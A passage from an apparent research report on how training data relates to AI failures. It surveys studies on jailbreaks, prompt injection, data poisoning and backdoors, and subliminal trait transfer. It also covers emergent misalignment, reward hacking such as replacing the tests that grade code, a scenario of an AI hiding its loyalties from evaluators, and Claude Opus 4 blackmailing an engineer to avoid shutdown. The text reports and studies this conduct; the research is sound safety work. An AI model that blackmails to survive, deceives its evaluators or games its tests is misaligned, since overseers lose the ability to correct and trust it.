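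Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests based on ones from the developers' own safety testing. When asked plainly, GPT-4 answered one of them and Claude none. The researchers then tried 28 attacks, and for every request, at least one attack worked on each model. To check the first cause, a conflict between refusing and following instructions, they reversed the part of one attack that created the conflict, and its success rate against GPT-4 fell from 25% to zero.

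Claude had apparently been trained against one family of attacks, and none of those attacks worked on it, but others still did. The training also made the model too cautious, and it refused even a harmless request written in the same style.

Wei and colleagues could not see how either company trained its model, so their evidence for the two causes is indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls their account a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for these failures "insufficiently understood".

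### One stream of text

Prompt injection is a related weakness in which a model follows an instruction that someone has planted in material it reads. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise an email that contains an instruction to do something else.

Prompt injection can happen because the model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. Special markers usually show where the developer's instructions end and the user's message begins. But the markers are tokens too, and the model has learned only from examples how much weight to give the text around them. Database software can avoid a similar problem by receiving the command and the data separately, so it never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such barrier because it uses the same process to interpret the whole sequence.

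Cleaning the training data would not prevent prompt injection, because the planted instructions reach the model after training, when someone is using it. Developers also can't train a model to ignore every instruction in a document, because users often want it to follow some, such as the steps in a manual. Training on more examples of planted instructions could help the model distinguish them from legitimate ones, but attackers can keep writing new ones. Developers can also limit the damage outside the model, for instance by having the assistant ask for approval before it sends anything.

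### Removing dangerous knowledge

If a model never learned a dangerous fact, a jailbreak can't make it reveal that fact. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text on dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and harmful uses. They were especially interested in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain.

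Each model trained on 550 billion tokens. To find the text to remove, the researchers had another language model extract 6,178 technical terms from relevant scientific papers. A document with at least two of these terms counted as suspicious. One version of the filter removed every suspicious document, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. A weaker version used a small classifier to recheck suspicious documents in the final stage and kept those that passed. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

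Most of the removed text was probably harmless. On a test set that included ordinary web documents, only 44% of the documents flagged by the word list were about the target subject, and even those could be accurate, lawful scientific papers. The filter worked by deliberately leaving a gap in what the training data covered.

Measuring the models' remaining knowledge was difficult. On WMDP-Bio, the standard multiple-choice test of biology related to biological threats, choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right. The researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. On the rest, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered models 34–35%, where guessing would score 25%. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of general knowledge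 and common sense, the filtered models scored about the same as the unfiltered model.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biology text related to the threats. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models protected by the best existing methods, which developers apply after pretraining. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes a forbidden subject. It quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, but the filtered models did not regain the knowledge.

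O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think an attacker would have more trouble getting suitable text. The public dataset they used is fairly harmless, and it and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

How well filtering resists retraining also depends on how researchers measure it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After training on only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the largest filtered model, with about a billion parameters, predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. This test may be easier to pass than an exam, because a model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary without learning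 many facts. The models were also smaller than O'Brien and colleagues'.

Glarou and Jaggi made relearning about twenty times slower, so that it took 2.1 million tokens, without removing any more text. They did this by adding a second training objective. At regular intervals during pretraining, they adjusted the model's parameters to make it worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had filtered out.

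### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when somebody provides it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The models trained on filtered data did well when given the abstract. A model connected to a search engine could therefore recover some of what the filter removed, although a person using the same search engine could also find it directly.

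Circuit breaking did better than filtering when the prompt contained the relevant text, because it interferes with how a model processes the subject as well as with what it has memorized. Circuit-broken models often failed to answer even with the abstract in the prompt. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no model withstood an attacker who both retrained it and supplied the relevant text.

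The researchers also tried adding false documents about biological threats to the training data, expecting that a misinformed model would be harder to correct than an ignorant one. This brought no clear benefit over filtering, and it raised the models' scores on some tests. They suspect the false documents still made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

### When cleaner data made attacks easier

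Filtering out harmful content in general has had less consistent results. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for safety from 0 (safest) to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it. After all the models had gone through the same kind of safety training, attacks on the ones they compared almost never worked. Because many companies train models further for their own purposes, the researchers also trained the models on school mathematics problems and attacked them again.

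| Pretraining text | Successful attacks after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus careful rewrites of moderately unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on the most harmful text | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why such content is harmful | 20.0% |

The model that learned from only the safest text was the easiest to attack. According to Maini and colleagues, this was because its training data contained no unsafe material, so it had not learned how to respond to such material. Losing useful information along with the unsafe text may also have contributed.

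The rewrites come much closer to the clean-data test than deletion does, because they replace bad text instead of leaving a gap. They lowered the attack success rate by about five points from the unfiltered level, while deletion raised it by five. The refusals and lessons lowered it further, but they also taught the model things the original text did not. Better pretraining data helped considerably, but a fifth of the attacks still worked. Maini and colleagues lowered the success rate to 8.4% by also marking unsafe passages with a warning tag during pretraining, then steering the model away from text likely to produce the tag when it was in use.

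Li, Chen and colleagues (*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, 2025) went further and deliberately added toxic text. They trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of filtered web text, plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. As expected, a model whose data was 10% 4chan wrote more toxic text than one trained only on the filtered text, with a toxicity score of 49.5 out of 100 against 41.4.

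The order reversed when the researchers used steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity as it writes. Under weak steering, the model that had seen 4chan scored 16.3 and the clean one 36.3, and the two predicted ordinary text almost equally well. The benefit shrank when the share of 4chan text rose beyond 10%.

Li and colleagues' hypothesis concerns how a model stores concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the model's internal activity, and a model has to fit many concepts into limited space, so some directions overlap. The researchers measure the overlap of concept i as

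max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j,

where each v is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means the concept is completely separate from the others, and 1 means it shares a direction with another. In a tiny artificial model, a concept's overlap fell sharply as its examples became more common. If toxicity works the same way, a model that has rarely seen it will mix it up with unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to suppress without damaging something else.

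The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker than the evidence on toxicity. Without steering, an automated attack worked on 80% of 200 harmful requests for the clean model and 82% for the model trained on data that included 4chan. With strong steering, it worked on 46% and 38.5%, respectively. That difference is 15 requests, some of which could be due to chance, and it appeared only when steering was used as a defence.

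### Knowledge and propensity

O'Brien and colleagues explain these mixed results by distinguishing knowledge from propensities, which are tendencies such as writing abuse or trying to comply with harmful requests. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so a filter can remove most of its sources. Propensities don't depend on rare facts, because a model can insult someone with words it learned from polite text, and trying to help with a harmful request is much like trying to help with any other.

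To test this, O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of Maini and colleagues' models, one of which was trained on filtered text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain to comply with harmful requests, and one kind of prompt-based attack worked on it much more often than on the other model. These results fit the distinction between knowledge and propensities, but the models were small, and O'Brien and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis. Nobody has yet trained the same large model on data filtered for knowledge and on data filtered for a propensity, then compared the results.

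Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give some of the best evidence that removing knowledge works, but also a complication. They removed medical knowledge from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, either by deleting whole documents or by hiding only the medical words and phrases. Hiding the medical tokens made the largest model as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. Deleting documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one thirtieth of the computing power. Both methods worked better on larger models.

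Rathi and Radford then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model with hidden medical tokens refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Removing knowledge can therefore also make refusals less accurate, depending on how developers remove it.

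They suggest that the successful model only had to separate words it had learned from words it hadn't. This would not work for toxicity, because a model sees most of the words in a toxic sentence in harmless contexts too. Even within medicine, the filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so developers could not easily have trained them to refuse questions about one and answer questions about the other.

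Experts have become more positive about shaping models through pretraining data. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) noted that harmful pretraining data sometimes improves a system's safety and sometimes reduces it. Its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, concludes that work on pretraining data can build strong safeguards against both harmful capabilities and harmful propensities, but warns that the experiments are expensive and prone to error. Maini and colleagues' results support the claim about propensities if work on pretraining data includes adding good examples. Some researchers also filter text about AI misbehaviour to try to change how models behave.

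Developers can combine filtering with other methods. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers of the language model Beam removed sexual content and sensitive personal information from its pretraining text. They still trained a separate model on safety and merged what it had learned into the final product.

### Brittle patterns in correct data

Research on image classifiers suggests that correct training data can itself make a model vulnerable. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that such changes work because classifiers rely on faint patterns that do predict the right label.

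Suppose a texture measures 0.3 in every picture of a cat and −0.3 in every picture of a dog. The texture identifies the animal perfectly, so a classifier trained in the ordinary way is likely to rely on it. But lowering the measurement by 0.4 in a picture of a cat makes it −0.1, and a negative value indicates a dog, although a person would still see a cat.

To show that such patterns exist, the researchers took photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, and chose a new class at random for each. They altered each photograph imperceptibly until a classifier assigned it to the new class, then labelled it with that class, so the labels looked wrong to a person. Yet a new classifier trained only on these pictures got 63.3% of ordinary test photographs right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and about 10% for guessing. It must have learned mainly from the faint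 patterns, which also helped it classify unaltered photographs.

In a second experiment, they made versions of the training pictures that kept mainly the patterns used by a classifier that was hard to fool. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a classifier that was also much harder to fool. Changing the data can therefore reduce the weakness, but an inspector looking for errors in the original photographs would have found nothing to change. The researchers also needed a robust classifier to begin with, and they got it by changing the objective. Ordinary training minimises the average error L(x, y) on pictures x with labels y. Robust training minimises the average of

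max L(x + δ, y) over all permitted small changes δ,

which is the error after the most damaging change. This discourages the classifier from relying on patterns that a small change can reverse.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that use predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in a particular trained model.

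The explanation only partly applies to language models. Wei and colleagues note that an adversarial example causes a mistake, whereas a jailbreak gets a model to use an ability it has. People can also usually read and understand a jailbreak, and one jailbreak may work for many requests. Attacks found by automated search, like the one Li and colleagues used, are more like adversarial examples.

Ilyas and colleagues think one adversarial example often fools several classifiers because they have all learned the same patterns from the data. Chang and colleagues found that different jailbreaks worked on identically trained language models, so these weaknesses seem more specific to individual models.

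### Safeguards in 2026

Companies that run models on their own servers can add protection that downloadable models lack, such as classifiers that check each prompt and answer. In January 2026, Rathi and Radford wrote that even these defences "fall to cheap-to-find jailbreaks". The cases they cite are from 2025, so they don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would resist jailbreaks. O'Brien and colleagues expect such classifiers to make attacks succeed much less often, but not to stop them completely.

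A low attack success rate in testing would be only partly reassuring. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A test also covers only the attacks its designers thought of, and an attacker needs to find just one that works.

### Verdict

Cleaning the texts and worked examples a model imitates would not eliminate jailbreaks. Removing dangerous knowledge limits what an attacker can get from a model, but the model can still use that knowledge if someone supplies it, and it may still try to comply with harmful requests. Deleting harmful text made some small models easier to attack, while replacing it with careful rewrites and refusals made one harder to attack.

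If ratings and safety tasks also count as training data, a large part of the cause of jailbreaks is that the examples of refusal cover fewer situations than the model can handle. Adding examples helps, but nobody can list every situation in advance. Even with full coverage, the conflict between helpfulness and refusal would remain, because it comes from the training objective.

Prompt injection depends on text the model receives during use, which is not training data. Training can make a model less likely to follow planted instructions, but the underlying cause is that the model receives instructions and other material in the same stream of text.

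## Failures that training data does cause

Some failures do begin in the training data. As earlier sections noted, fine-tuning examples make some models more sycophantic, and filtering out dangerous science leaves a model ignorant of it. The experiments in this section are the strongest evidence that training data can cause failures, because the researchers changed only the data and measured how the model's behaviour changed. In several of them, though, inspecting the data would not have revealed that it was harmful.

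### Learning from text about AI

The web contains much writing about AI, including research on dangerous systems and science fiction about evil ones. A model trained to act as an AI assistant might learn from this text how an AI is expected to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varying only the text about AI.

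Each model trained on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, the researchers used a blocklist to remove text about AI or menacing non-human minds. They replaced the removed documents, about 9% of the total, with repeats of others. Two other models trained on all the original text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. The synthetic documents described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other.

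The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can either make it faithful to the developers' goals or make it loyal to the model's own goals and hide this from evaluators. Tice and colleagues call the second choice misaligned. They based some scenarios on articles and podcasts about AI safety and others on textbooks, and wrote synthetic documents only for the first group. The textbook scenarios therefore test whether the lessons from those documents carry over to new situations.

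| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions | Article questions after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

All four models later went through the same fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, then the same preference training on 270,000 pairs of answers.

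Ordinary web text about AI was clearly part of the cause, since removing it lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. But the filtered model still made many such choices, even though its training data contained almost nothing about AI. After later training, its advantage over the unfiltered model shrank to four points, while the model trained on text about well-behaved AI kept an advantage of about 22 points.

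The documents about bad behaviour raised the rate slightly on the article questions and not at all on the textbook ones, and after later training, the model trained on them did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to correct, as Li and colleagues found with toxic text. Timing also mattered. When the researchers added about a tenth as many of these documents, but only in the last 1% of base training, the rate rose to 74% and was still 46% after later training.

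A choice between two written options is a crude measure of how a model would act. The researchers had the resources to train each model only once, and their later training included no reinforcement learning with automatic checks. They also tested Olmo 3 7B, which was trained without any of these synthetic documents. It made the misaligned choice 15% of the time, close to the 13% of the best model in the table, so such documents are probably not the only way to get a low rate.

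Most of the removed text would have passed the clean-data test. A research paper about deceptive AI can be accurate, and a novel about a murderous robot is lawful and harmless. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that data shapes behaviour, but much weaker evidence that errors in data do.

Training on text about reward hacking can also make a model more likely to do it. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic generated one set of documents claiming that Claude often hacks its rewards and another claiming that it never does. The documents discussed hacking but contained no examples of it. In the largest model they tested, the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second lowered it to 3.5%. In a smaller Haiku model, the first set raised the rate from 4.1% to 7.2%, and the second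 lowered it to 2.9%.

Some of Hu and colleagues' criteria for hacking were loose enough to count honest answers. One, for example, was using pretentious language in a review of a painting. They also measured a more blatant hack, in which the model tries to replace the tests that grade its code, and found that attempts rose from 0.02% to 0.09% of answers. Realistic later training brought these attempts back to about zero and removed nearly all of the increase in deception, but some subtler effects survived. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary, and they used up to 150 million tokens of these documents, which is a very large amount.

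### Broad misbehaviour from narrow examples

A small set of plainly bad examples can do much more damage. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it.

As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, and did so more than 80% of the time. But in conversations unrelated to code, it also asserted that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave harmful advice. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. On a selected set of harmless questions, 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none before the fine-tuning. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

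When the researchers trained on secure code instead, the broad misbehaviour did not appear, so the insecure code caused it. Other groups have produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports.

In another comparison, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. This model did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues conclude that the model responds to the intent an answer seems to reveal, as well as to its content. Secretly adding a flaw to a stranger's program suggests malice in a way that supplying one to a teacher who asked for it doesn't. A scanner that checked only the code would flag both datasets, though only one produced the harmful model.

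Most of these experiments used examples written by language models. Betley and colleagues mention one study that used incorrect answers written by people and also found broad misalignment, but the misaligned models were often incoherent too. Researchers do not yet know how often the scattered bad examples in an ordinary dataset cause this effect by accident.

### A few poisoned documents

Attackers often poison training data to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until the prompt contains a particular trigger. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, which made a model write gibberish when the prompt contained the trigger. The same number worked on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on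 more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. An attacker might therefore not need to control any particular share of the data.

Random checks are almost useless against so few documents. China's technical standard asks people to check at least 4,000 items. If a collection of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, the chance that a sample of 4,000 includes even one is about

4,000 × 250 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.001,

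or one in a thousand. The person checking would also have to recognise it.

The poison may not be recognisable, which would make a targeted search less effective. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that survived eleven defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. The paper reports that even someone who knows exactly how the attacker made the poison can't filter it out, and recommends also examining the trained model. The attack adapts an effect that researchers first found in lists of numbers.

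### A preference hidden in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pick up another model's traits from data with no apparent connection to them. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else, then fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the student, on the remaining sequences. The student had never seen the instruction about owls, but it named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version of the study published in *Nature*).

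More worryingly, misalignment passed on in the same way. The researchers trained a student on the output of a teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, after removing 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. About 10% of the student's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, roughly ten times the rate for students of well-behaved teachers. In another test, the student learned from the teacher's worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers had removed every wrong solution and any sign of misalignment, but about 8% of this student's answers were still misaligned, against less than 1% for the comparison models.

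Cloud and colleagues proved that something like this can happen in any neural network when teacher and student start from the same parameters. The reason is easiest to see if all the changes are small and the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Suppose that learning to like owls moved the teacher's parameters by d. On some unrelated input, such as a list of numbers, its outputs then change by about Jd, where J records how strongly each output responds to each parameter. A student that takes one small step towards those outputs moves its own parameters by ηJᵀJd, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the two movements is

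d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²,

which is a square multiplied by a positive number and so can't be negative. Copying the teacher on any input therefore moves the student partly in the teacher's direction, or in rare cases at right angles to it. If that direction made the teacher fonder of owls, it will usually do the same to the student.

If the two models start from different parameters, they have different values of J and the argument no longer works. In the experiments, traits did not pass between most pairs of different models. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same parameters.

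Asking the model to inspect the data would not have helped. When the researchers put the number sequences in a prompt instead of training on them, the model's preference for the teacher's animal did not increase.

### Was the effect an artefact?

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that the effect depends on a particular method of training. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. If W₀ is a table of parameters in the original model, the fine-tuned model uses

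W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where B and A are two much smaller tables, α sets the strength of the addition, and r, the rank, limits how complicated it can be.

Nief and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen2.5 7B. In low-rank training, the teacher's preference for an animal passed on best at middling ranks, with cats strongest at rank 8 and eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the parameters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found that the effect needed low-rank training. In Nief and colleagues' work, the effect also depended on the prompt. After training on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, one student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 13% when tested with none. The untrained model's rate was 9%.

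Several replies contradict the claim about full fine-tuning. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a post on LessWrong, used the same Qwen model and found two reasons for the earlier result. Nief and colleagues had used a single learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, although the best rate depends on the rank. They had also used only 10,000 examples, too few for full fine-tuning, which passed on the preference when the number rose towards a million. Variety mattered too, because at high ranks two passes through 25,800 different examples worked better than forty passes through the same 10,000. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also obtained transfer under full fine-tuning, using a stronger version of the effect.

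*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found subliminal learning under full fine-tuning too, in a model with only 160 million parameters. It also found transfer between models with different starting parameters, pretraining text and designs, which Cloud and colleagues had mostly failed to find, but this transfer was usually much weaker. Among students that ended up with a stronger preference than any comparison student, the median increase was 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and less than one point when they differed in both starting parameters and the order of their training text.

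So subliminal learning is not merely a by-product of LoRA. Its sensitivity to prompts, a separate finding, may still make the effect unreliable in practice. Nief and colleagues also could not examine the strongest original results, because those came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service and OpenAI does not disclose how it works.

### Can an inspector establish that data is clean?

Showing that a dataset will do no harm is much harder than finding a false statement or an insecure program in it, because the harm may come from a pattern across many items. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher model used each number, then had a computer draw new numbers at random with the same frequencies. The new sequences had no other connection with the teacher, but they still passed on 40–92% of the original effect in the small models and 5–36% in four larger ones. No single sequence could have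 revealed the problem. An inspector could compare the frequencies with those from an unbiased model, but would first have to guess that frequencies were worth checking.

The data need not even come from a biased model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method called Logit-Linear Selection, which picks examples out of an existing dataset. It takes ordinary preference data and gives each pair of chosen and rejected answers the score

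[log p(chosen | s) − log p(rejected | s)] − [log p(chosen) − log p(rejected)].

Here p is the probability a model gives to an answer to the prompt, and s is an added instruction such as "You love owls". The score is high when the instruction strengthens the model's preference for the chosen answer. The experimenters in the LessWrong post kept the 5% of pairs with the highest scores and trained a small model on them, without the instruction. The model then mentioned owls more often in its stories. Every pair in such a selection could be a good answer correctly preferred to a worse one, so the trait comes entirely from the selection of pairs.

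Cloud and colleagues conclude that safety checks may have to cover where data came from and which models produced it. Those records would help with a biased teacher model, but they would help less with data selected from respectable sources, unless they also showed how someone selected it.

### Forecasting what a dataset will do

Another approach is to predict a dataset's effect before training on it. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a test with more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a given failure, such as sycophancy or deception, significantly more common. They found the answers by training 17 models on 32 datasets and measuring 16 failures with multiple-choice questions.

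Leading language models forecast poorly when shown only a sample of the data. A forecaster's score was how often it gave a higher probability to a case where the failure increased than to one where it didn't. Guessing would score 0.5, and the language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

Their own system scored 0.80 on models and datasets it had not seen before. A language model first searches the dataset and writes a report on any harmful patterns. The system uses this report to estimate how strongly the data pushes the model being trained towards the failure in question and towards misbehaviour in general. A simple statistical formula combines these two estimates with how often the failure appeared in earlier training runs and how prone the model being trained already is to it. The formula gave nearly all the weight between the two estimates to the one for misbehaviour in general, which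 fits the finding that narrow bad examples have broad effects.

The researchers then used the forecasts to filter 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public chatbot dataset. All 1,000 had already passed OpenAI's content checks. On the multiple-choice questions, filtering with forecasts led to the smallest increase in misaligned answers for all four models, though it tied with an ordinary filter for one. But the results were mixed when they compared it with deleting the same number of conversations at random. In long test conversations with GPT-4.1, the increase in bad behaviour was 0.09 with the filter and 0.13 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

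Chen and colleagues say that forecasts need to improve before developers can rely on them to choose data, and their evidence covers only fine-tuning on sets of 1,000 examples. Even so, the system could have flagged many of the harmful datasets before anyone trained on them, because it estimated the effect of a whole dataset on a particular model, which checking items for errors can't do.

### Teaching a model why

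Training data can also correct bad behaviour that no obvious flaw in the data explains. In 2025, Anthropic tested models in fictional situations where they could protect themselves by doing something clearly wrong. In one, a model learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a summary for general readers, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of trials, while every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in none.

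The technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the rewards used in later training mostly did not encourage the blackmail, partly because further training of this kind reduced it slightly. The researchers think the main cause was a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools. On their account, when the model met an unfamiliar situation, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how an AI in a dramatic story behaves. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

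The researchers first tried to add the missing cases by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests and showed the model behaving properly. The average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers under an instruction to think carefully about ethics, and deleted the instruction before training. Training on these answers, which explained why the model was refusing, reduced the rate to about 3%. A similar method taught GPT-4o-mini to cheat by training it on honest answers, but here the reasoning that came with the answers was good.

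Conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma worked even better, although they were unlike the tests. Three million tokens of these did as much good as about 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the tests, and the resulting model also behaved better in a broader audit. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, the rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

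Anthropic also trained models on documents about its constitution and on stories about admirable AI characters. Together these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvements lasted through reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues had much less success with stories, possibly because their models were smaller or because so much of each story was about other things.

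The first remedy shows that correct data can still be poor training data. All 10,000 examples showed the right behaviour, but the model learned little from them. The better examples showed the same behaviour and explained the reasons for it.

### Causing, curing and explaining

These experiments leave little doubt that data can cause or cure a behaviour. The data-centric framing depends on a separate claim, that bad data is why the behaviour occurs in the models people use. Evidence for the first claim is often mistaken for evidence for the second, but a behaviour that can be cured by changing the data may still have another cause.

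Experiments that add harmful training data show only that such data can cause a failure. Betley and colleagues showed that training on insecure code can make a model malicious, but a company whose chatbot turns malicious may never have trained it on such code. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, training on documents about reward hacking roughly doubled the rate of reward hacking, but the two models were already hacking in more than 4% of answers before that training.

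Reducing a failure by adding helpful training data doesn't identify its cause either. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude learned from science fiction to expect AI characters to behave badly. Training on stories about good AI characters reduced Claude's bad behaviour, which fits their explanation, but good examples might also outweigh a tendency that came from somewhere else. To find out, someone would have to retrain Claude from scratch without the science fiction.

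Tice and colleagues did this on a smaller scale, and their results are the best evidence here that existing web text causes a failure. Removing text about AI eliminated about a third of the misaligned choices on one set of questions and almost half on the other. The cause of the rest is unknown. Some may reflect a small model's limited ability to choose between two options, since random answers would be misaligned half the time.

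Data and other causes can also act together. In a further experiment, Hu and colleagues took models that had read different documents about reward hacking and trained them with reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded it. All the models learned to hack more, and this happened even without the documents. But the documents did influence how the models responded to the faulty reward. Those that had read that Claude often hacks its rewards reasoned much more about how to get a high score. Kutasov and colleagues likewise do not claim that their training content would stop a model from learning to hack if its tasks rewarded hacking.

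## What rules about data leave unexamined

A regulator who had read every document in Claude's training data would still not know whether its later training tasks rewarded hacking. Rules about data also reveal little about how a model behaves in unfamiliar conditions, how well it resists attack, or what happens when several AI systems work alongside each other. Regulators could demand evidence on all of these, and EU regulators have started to ask about some.

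### Evidence about rewards, new conditions and attacks

The most direct evidence about a reward is the program that computes it, along with a record of which text the developer applied it to. The record matters because a sound penalty can do harm when applied to the wrong text, as when Google accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning. If another model gives the score, there is no short program to read, but a regulator can ask for its scores on chosen pairs of answers. Pairs in which one answer agrees with a user's mistake and the other corrects it would show how often the reward favours agreement.

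A regulator could also ask for a random sample of the answers that earned full marks at several points in training. Sampling works much better here than for poisoned documents, because training makes a successful cheat common. If 1% of the top-scoring answers cheat, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one that does (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). By the end of the LeetCode experiment, cheating was so common that a sample of five would almost certainly have included a cheat. Sampling works only if the company has kept the answers and the reader can recognise a cheat.

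An average test score is weak evidence of how a model will perform in unfamiliar conditions. A developer could list what stayed constant throughout training, such as the position of the coin or the make of the camera, and report how the model performs when each one changes. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show whether a weakness comes from the training method or appears in only one copy of the model. For factual questions, the developer could report wrong answers separately from refusals to guess.

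An attack's success rate means little without the number of attempts. If a jailbreak works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A regulator could therefore ask for success rates after one, ten and a thousand attempts by testers who can adapt to the defences. For a model that anyone can download, the tests should include retraining it. For an agent that reads email or web pages, the regulator could ask which actions it can take without a person's approval, because those actions determine how much damage an instruction planted in that text can do.

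### A team of agents that missed sepsis

Testing models one at a time can miss failures that appear only when they work together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of nine agents running on the same Claude model, giving both the same job. In the team, one agent managed the project and divided the work among eight coding agents.

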